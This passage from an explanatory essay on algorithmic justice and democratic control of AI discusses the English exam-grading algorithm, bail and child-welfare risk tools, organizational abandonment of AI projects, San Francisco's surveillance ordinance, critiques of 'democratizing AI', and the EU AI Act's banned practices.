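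Zimmermann also says that working-class students and students of color did especially badly. The class difference was modest. The share of grades at C or above fell below teachers' predictions by about ten percentage points for the poorest students and eight for the most affluent. Ofqual reported no evidence that the model had introduced bias by ethnicity.

After students protested in the streets, the government abandoned the algorithm on August 17, four days after the results came out. Students received their teachers' predictions, or the model's grade if it was higher. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, so grades from 2020 were no longer comparable with those from other years. Most people seem to have thought that abandoning the algorithm was worth this drawback.

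Zimmermann's diagnosis is largely technical. The model had no good way to express the uncertainty in its predictions, and it did not allow for schools that had improved quickly. Engineers could have worked on both problems. But the protesters Zimmermann describes also complained that they had never had a chance to prove themselves. A more accurate model would still have graded them partly on the results of earlier students at their school. Teachers' predictions were also guesses, and may have been biased, but at least they were about the individual student.

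### Would people decide more fairly?

The exam case had an alternative that most people could accept, but often the alternative to an algorithm is a busy official with a good deal of unchecked power. The philosopher Lily Hu presses this point in a 2024 review for Boston Review of *Algorithms for the People*, by the political theorist and British member of Parliament Josh Simons.

Hu's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses when somebody reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The tool produces a score from details in the county's case management system. By default, the county investigates if the score is above one threshold and doesn't if it is below another. Staff can override the default, but the county records and reviews these decisions.

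Simons worries that the tool raises the stakes of these decisions and displaces human judgment, and he imagines a caseworker with empathy and knowledge of the history of racism in American welfare. Hu thinks this caseworker is unrealistic. Real caseworkers have good and bad days, low pay and unconscious biases. Hu cites the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who calls the child welfare system a form of "benevolent terror" and describes caseworkers who search family homes with police officers and rarely bother to get a warrant. Hu suggests that if Simons had pictured one of those caseworkers, he might have seen some benefit in limiting their discretion.

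In Hu's view, these decisions were political before the algorithm was introduced, and keeping the old system is as much a political choice as adopting a new one. Hu adds that algorithms can make the old system easier to audit, much as Mullainathan argued about bias in hiring and health care.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats refusal as the safe option, but less so for the objection to unjust institutions, as Hu's use of Roberts shows. Roberts mainly objects that the system has the power to break up poor families and uses it unjustly, so making caseworkers' decisions more consistent would not answer her. Hu similarly says that in policing, focusing on "bad apples" or a tool's technical features distracts from what the institution has the power to do.

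The most striking numbers on Hu's side of the argument come from bail. In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on hundreds of thousands of cases from New York City and simulated using it in place of the judges. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same share of defendants, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. New York's judges were jailing about a quarter of defendants, so a 41.9 percent cut would free roughly ten more of every hundred.

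Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing judges who see similar cases but differ in strictness. They could start with the decisions of lenient judges, then compare the additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed with those the algorithm would have jailed.

In the main simulation, "crime" meant only failing to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only that risk. The simulation also assumed that courts would follow the algorithm, and Kentucky's experience suggests that they may not. Still, the results make it hard to claim that leaving the decision to judges is the cautious choice, because some people would be in jail only because a judge had misjudged them.

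### When a better prediction is not enough

The simulation takes it for granted that jailing people before trial is acceptable if they are risky enough. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, two American law professors, asked how risky that is in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022). They began with the usual legal justification, which is that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. As the defendants have not been convicted of anything, the harm to them counts in full. Detention is then justified only if:

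probability of the crime × harm of the crime > harm of the detention

Stevenson and Mayson estimated the harms by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given length of time in jail. Suppose that people on average consider a month in jail one-fifth as bad as being robbed. Jailing a defendant for a month to prevent a robbery would then make sense only if the defendant had more than a 20 percent chance of committing one during that month.

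The actual answers implied that even a short stay in jail is a grave harm, so that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The choices were hypothetical, and people may misjudge how they would feel about a month in jail or a robbery. The calculation also leaves out any deterrent effect that detention might have on others. But a tool would have to be far better than the present ones to close a gap this large.

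This finding counts against judges at least as much as against algorithms. If the best statistical tools cannot identify defendants who are dangerous enough to jail, a judge probably cannot do so in a few minutes. The criticism is of the practice of detention, and does not settle what a court should do with the tool in the meantime.

Whether refusing an algorithm does good depends on what the state would do without it. If the state would keep jailing a quarter of defendants whatever reformers say, refusing the algorithm could keep thousands of people in jail who would have been released with it. If the state might instead end most pretrial detention, the algorithm offers much less, and it could do harm by making detention look scientific. Its value also depends on which of the two simulated gains the state chooses. Using better predictions to jail fewer people reduces the injustice that Stevenson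 and Mayson describe, but using them to jail the same number more efficiently leaves most of it in place. Opponents of the algorithm therefore have to say what would replace it, and supporters have to defend pretrial detention on grounds other than better predictions.

### Why organizations abandon AI systems

Organizations' reasons for abandoning an AI system may differ from philosophers' reasons for refusing one. Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied organizations' reasons in *To Build or Not to Build?*. They reviewed research, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the possible reasons for dropping a system into six groups: ethical concerns, feedback from the people involved or affected, difficulties in development, organizational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal worries. They then applied these categories to real cases from two sources.

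One source was a public database of AI incidents and controversies. In 91 of its 2,109 entries, an organization had abandoned a system, and 77 of these systems had already been deployed. Ethical concerns, most often about discrimination or privacy, were a factor in 81 of the 91 cases. Feedback such as public backlash and expert criticism was a factor in about half, and legal concerns in about 40 percent.

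The other source was a survey of people who work on AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, many of which had ended before deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to the abandonment of only three and were never the only reason. Those three were a chatbot for public assistance applications, a program for identifying high-risk labor operations, and a tool to support software engineers. All 12 projects had development problems, such as a lack of suitable data or poor performance. Seven had organizational problems, such as changing priorities or weak support from leaders, and six lacked resources or could be replaced by something similar that was easier to buy.

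The contrast is suggestive, but the two sets of cases are not comparable. People add entries to the database because a system has caused harm or controversy, so ethical concerns would naturally be common there. The survey is tiny, and its participants volunteered through professional networks. They may also have found it easier to tell a researcher that a project ran out of data than that it was wrong. The study does show that ethical objections are often raised in the public cases, usually after a system is already in use, and that projects can end quietly for reasons that have little to do with justice.

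Abandonment is not always final. Chappidi and Singh excluded many database cases because the organization had only paused the system, moved it or changed a feature. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Many survey participants expected their organizations to return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff.

The survey also collected five examples of projects that participants thought their organizations should have dropped but did not. None of the five participants cited an ethical concern. One had warned a client that the system might make up information, but the client wanted a product that used AI. Most participants said their organizations had no formal process for deciding whether to build a system, so nobody was responsible for asking whether to use AI at all.

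## Who should decide, and what followed in scholarship and law

Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim want the public to ask whether to use a system at all, and to ask before anyone deploys it.

Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim begin by arguing against the belief that AI development is inevitable. If it were, people would have nothing to deliberate about. They call this belief "learned helplessness" and answer that building and deploying a system involves choices that people could make differently. The Hastings Center quotes their statement that responsibility for those choices "cannot simply be offloaded and outsourced" to developers and companies.

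Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim distinguish ex ante questions, asked before deployment, such as whether a system should be used at all, from ex post questions, such as who answers for the harm it causes. They argue that accountability after the fact will not reflect the concerns of the people most affected unless society as a whole can first ask the ex ante questions. They therefore call changing the democratic agenda "a prerequisite to tackling algorithmic injustice".

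Suppose a police department buys a face recognition program that leads officers to arrest the wrong man. If nobody debated the purchase, an inquiry will probably judge the department by its own goals, asking about error rates and whether officers followed the manual. The man's neighbors might say they never wanted the police to scan their faces, but by then the department will have paid for the program and built its work around it.

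That is a good reason to ask early, but "prerequisite" is too strong, because harm sometimes starts the debate. England's students had no say over the exam algorithm before it graded them, yet they forced the government to drop it within four days.

The essay also has to explain why citizens, rather than a competent regulator, should ask these questions. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, find that the essay says more about how to democratize AI than about why. Many other writers argue that participation produces better systems, but that reasoning makes participation unnecessary whenever experts would do better alone. Wielinga and Buijsman argue instead that developers must listen to the people who live under a system in order to treat them as equals, whether or not listening improves the result.

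Wielinga and Buijsman draw partly on a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Participants thought the algorithm was fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and override it, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as a sign that people value being heard, but they acknowledge that participants may instead have satisfied themselves that no better division existed. The experiment measured only whether people felt the procedure was fair, so a company could use the result just as well to win acceptance for a bad system.

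Their other argument comes from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that a just society lets people help determine the conditions they act under. This supports giving people a say in the systems that shape their lives. The essay calls for oversight by "all members of society", but also for giving more power to the "communities most impacted by algorithmic bias". The two groups may want different things.

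### San Francisco's surveillance ordinance

The essay's example of democratic oversight is the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, passed in 2019 by eight votes to one. The ordinance made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology, or information obtained from it. It bound only city departments, so it did not stop a shop from scanning its customers, although A/UK described it as a ban on facial recognition in public areas.

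For other surveillance technology, such as license plate readers, the ordinance set up an approval procedure. A department had to publish documents on matters such as data handling and staff training, and the board had to hold a public meeting. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group, the board could approve the technology only if it found that:

- the benefits outweighed the costs;
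- the department's policies would protect civil rights;
- no community or group would suffer a disparate impact.

Departments also had to seek approval for technology they already owned when the law took effect in July 2019. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors required departments to report data after approval, so that the board and the public could verify that departments were following the safeguards. The ordinance thus covered both ex ante and ex post questions.

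San Francisco's law left decisions to the Board of Supervisors, but they were to follow "meaningful public input", which was to have "significant weight". The law also had gaps. It made an exception for emergencies involving imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the San Francisco Police Department later filed emergency reports on the civil unrest of May 2020 and on a drone operation in January 2021. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, the face recognition ban does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. Later in 2019, the Board of Supervisors reworded the ban to cover face recognition on software, products and devices issued by the city.

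Voters made the largest change. In March 2024, 60 percent of them backed Proposition E, a ballot measure supported by Mayor London Breed, according to a WIRED report that HITB republished. Police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the board. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, they may then continue "unless the Board adopts an ordinance that disapproves the Policy". Board inaction, which used to keep new technology out of use, now leaves it in use. Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* quotes a member of the mayor's staff describing the arrangement as "a one-year pilot period to experiment".

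Proposition E also exempted police cameras and drones from the approval procedure. The police must still hold a community meeting before installing a public camera, but under the San Francisco Police Department's *Chapter 19*, the police chief reviews a summary of the feedback and then decides.

The face recognition ban is still in the code, and a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said that Proposition E did not change it. But in its official description for voters, the city said the measure would allow cameras and drones "including those with facial recognition technology". The ban is in a chapter of the code that no longer applies to police cameras and drones, so whether it still covers them is open to argument.

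This history is awkward for the essay because elected representatives imposed strict oversight and citizens later relaxed it by direct vote. In 2019 the coalition behind the ordinance praised the board for "bringing democratic oversight to surveillance technology", in a statement published by the ACLU of Northern California. Five years later the same ACLU branch called Proposition E "dangerous and misleading".

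A defender of the essay can fairly reply that a yes-or-no vote is not deliberation. As San Francisco Public Press' *Proposition E* explains, the measure also covered drone use in vehicle chases, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of any particular surveillance tool. Still, anyone who wants the public to decide has to be prepared for results like this one.

### Himmelreich's objections

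The most direct attack on this kind of proposal is by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. The abstract of Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) attributes the call for democratization to "several authors" without naming them. Its target is the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, "from development and design to deployment", which closely matches what the essay asks for. Himmelreich makes five objections:

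1. The call rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing governance.
3. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
4. It is "morally myopic", so the public will overlook some moral problems and create others.
5. It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompt it.

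The objection that new oversight would be redundant is only partly right. Legislatures, courts and agencies already regulate policing and lending, and a new public body for every algorithm would duplicate their work. But existing institutions do not always consider, before a technology is deployed, whether it should be used at all. San Francisco, for example, needed an ordinance to make its departments seek approval before they used surveillance technology.

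The objection about resources is harder to answer. Meetings take time, and a nurse working nights has less of it than a retired engineer, so open participation can give the most influence to people who already have plenty. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* (Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2024), a review that started from more than 3,000 articles, names AI's opacity, its changeability and the resources it requires as obstacles to meaningful public involvement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares the aim of making AI democratically legitimate but prefers indirect oversight, partly because direct participation would heavily burden citizens. It also suggests that AI could help people deliberate together. San Francisco's procedure was slow even though an elected board made the decisions. In 2024, five years after the law took effect, the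 Board of Supervisors was still legislating about existing technology that awaited an approved policy.

Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leave AI to companies. He says the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". San Francisco's ordinance, in its original form, fits his proposal rather well, because police had to explain themselves in public to an elected board that could refuse them. The essay's best example therefore supports Himmelreich's remedy at least as much as the broad participation he opposes.

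### When the majority is the problem

Himmelreich's last objection is the most fundamental. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, explains that Himmelreich mainly conceives of democracy as either competitive elections or a fair way of adding up people's preferences. Both conceptions are neutral about what people prefer. If most residents of a city feel safer with more patrols in a minority neighborhood, a fair vote will lead to more patrols there.

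Fairness measures that redistribute benefits also lack public support, as Narayanan notes in an essay on algorithmic fairness. Voters might well reject, for example, Chouldechova's suggestion of separate risk cutoffs for Black and white defendants. Letting voters rather than engineers make decisions about fairness could therefore lead to less of it. But leaving those decisions to experts has a problem too, since a correction the public dislikes may be reversed after the next election.

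Lin's preferred solution is to change how the public decides. In a deliberative mini-public, organizers select people at random, give them information and have them discuss a question with the help of moderators. In 2019, Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two citizens' juries on how much accuracy to give up for AI systems that people can understand. Lin cites studies suggesting that such groups can overcome some individual biases. Random selection also removes the advantage of people with more free time, at least among those who accept the invitation.

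But somebody has to choose the question a jury considers. A jury asked to trade accuracy against explainability may never get to ask whether the system should exist, which is the essay's main question. Lin also asks whether governments and companies will follow a mini-public's advice when it does not suit them. Meta has used such forums to gather views on generative AI. Lin warns of "democracy washing", in which the label "democratizing AI" protects a practice from scrutiny.

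In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to the skeptics in general. They describe eight "traps", arguments against democratization that seem plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions. They accept that democratization may well have drawbacks and argue only against dismissing it too early. This is more cautious than the essay, which made a change in the democratic agenda a condition of progress.

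In an article for Publix, Zimmermann disputes the claim that only large technology companies are skilled and fast enough to compete with undemocratic rivals, and that the public should therefore let them decide. Zimmermann asks how to increase "direct democratic control over AI in practice", and calls journalists and activists "the essential catalyst". This fits much of what happened in earlier cases, where ProPublica's reporters, Amsterdam's Participation Council and England's students all put pressure on officials without winning a vote. However, activists are not representative of the public either, so their influence needs a justification other than majority support.

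### Simons's equality duties

Josh Simons offers a more concrete answer to the problem of unjust majorities. According to Lily Hu's Boston Review article on his book, he proposes an AI Equality Act that would put "positive equality duties" on every institution using predictive tools. Each institution would have to show that it had made reasonable efforts to keep its decision-making systems from compounding social inequalities and, in some contexts, to make those systems reduce inequality.

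Under such a law, a welfare office would have to show what it had done in advance about a scoring system's effects. It could not defend the system merely by showing that no individual had proved discrimination in court. Because the duty would come from national law, a local majority could not easily waive it. But a national majority would have to pass the law, and could repeal it.

Simons's other proposal is to treat companies such as Google and Meta, which provide much of the infrastructure for public discussion, as "democratic utilities" that citizens would help to design and govern. Private companies that everyone depends on, such as electricity suppliers, are traditionally treated as public utilities under a state regulator, but Simons thinks it too dangerous to give state appointees that much control over public debate. Possible methods for involving citizens and limiting commercial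 influence include citizens' assemblies and a firewall between the infrastructure and advertising revenue.

The two proposals are somewhat in tension. The equality duties commit institutions in advance to not deepening inequality. Yet Simons also writes that what matters is the processes people use to question and revise the values a predictive tool serves, not which values it serves at a given moment. Hu notices a similar tension and answers that deeper democracy is itself an end, and that people have to win the power to live it out. She doubts that assemblies and firewalls would be enough to put democracy ahead of profit, and expects that any attempt "will not come without a fight".

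### The essay's influence

Later scholars have taken up the essay mainly for its claim about who should decide. Lin lists it among academic calls to democratize AI and quotes its demand that affected communities have power "at the design stage". Wielinga and Buijsman treat it as a principled call that needs a fuller justification. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, cite both the essay and Himmelreich, and distinguish four things that people mean by the phrase:

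- letting more people use AI;
- letting more people help develop it;
- sharing its profits;
- giving people a say in how society governs it.

The essay is about the last of these. Seger and colleagues think "democratization" should refer to that one, and that a company offering its model to everybody should speak of "broad accessibility" instead. The distinction matters because wider access can work against public control. For example, a city cannot easily decide to do without a tool that anyone can download.

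These three papers show that the essay became a reference point in a specialist debate, but not that it changed how anybody builds or buys a system. Outside universities, its early readers included bloggers such as the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes, who picked out the passage on ex ante and ex post questions. A/UK called San Francisco's ordinance a good precedent and thought Britain might need "a degree of localist militancy" as London's police introduced facial recognition.

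The essay's influence is clearest in Zimmermann's own later work. The conversation published by Zimmermann and Lord repeats the phrase "learned helplessness" and discusses the lack of democratic accountability for powerful companies. "Stop Building Bad AI" developed the essay's claim about non-deployment, and the article with Lee-Stronach developed the essay's claim about procedures in an unjust society. The 2025 paper defends the essay's claim about democracy, which is also the subject of Zimmermann's planned book, *Democratizing AI*.

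Other writers have reached similar conclusions, though the similarity alone does not show that the essay influenced them. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, argues that tuning algorithms leaves the power structure around them in place. *Position* (2025) proposes a "right to AI", under which communities would collectively own and manage data. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, want to replace fairness as the basis of algorithmic ethics with repair and redress for those whom algorithms have harmed. Their proposal goes further than the essay because it addresses what society owes people for past injustice as well as who should control future systems.

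### Bans in European and American law

The European Union has gone furthest in banning the deployment of some AI systems by law, though its decision has no known link to the essay. Article 5 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices, most with limits or exceptions.

| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only if they distort behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
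| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same condition |
| Social scoring | Only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Collecting face images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Only if the collection is untargeted |
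| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation | Does not cover labeling lawfully acquired data sets, or certain sorting of biometric data in law enforcement |
| Live biometric identification in public places by police | Allowed for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes |

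Police can use the exceptions for live identification only if national law permits it and, except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority has authorized it in advance. The act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

Several of these bans depend on a system's purpose rather than its accuracy, as the essay's argument requires. A commercial version of the Stanford tool for guessing sexual orientation from faces would be illegal in Europe however accurate it was. But the bans largely don't cover the essay's main example, predictive policing. The ban on crime prediction applies to forecasts about individuals, while the systems the essay describes forecast where crime will happen. San Francisco's original ban on face recognition was also stricter than Europe's, since it had no exception for finding suspects.

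The bans have applied since February 2, 2025. That November the European Commission proposed postponing many of the act's rules for high-risk systems, which include many welfare and hiring tools, but the proposal did not postpone the bans.

Some US legislators now ask whether anyone should build the most capable general models. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The case for such a ban rests more on the risk of catastrophe than on injustice, whereas the essay argues for moving that risk away from the center of debate.
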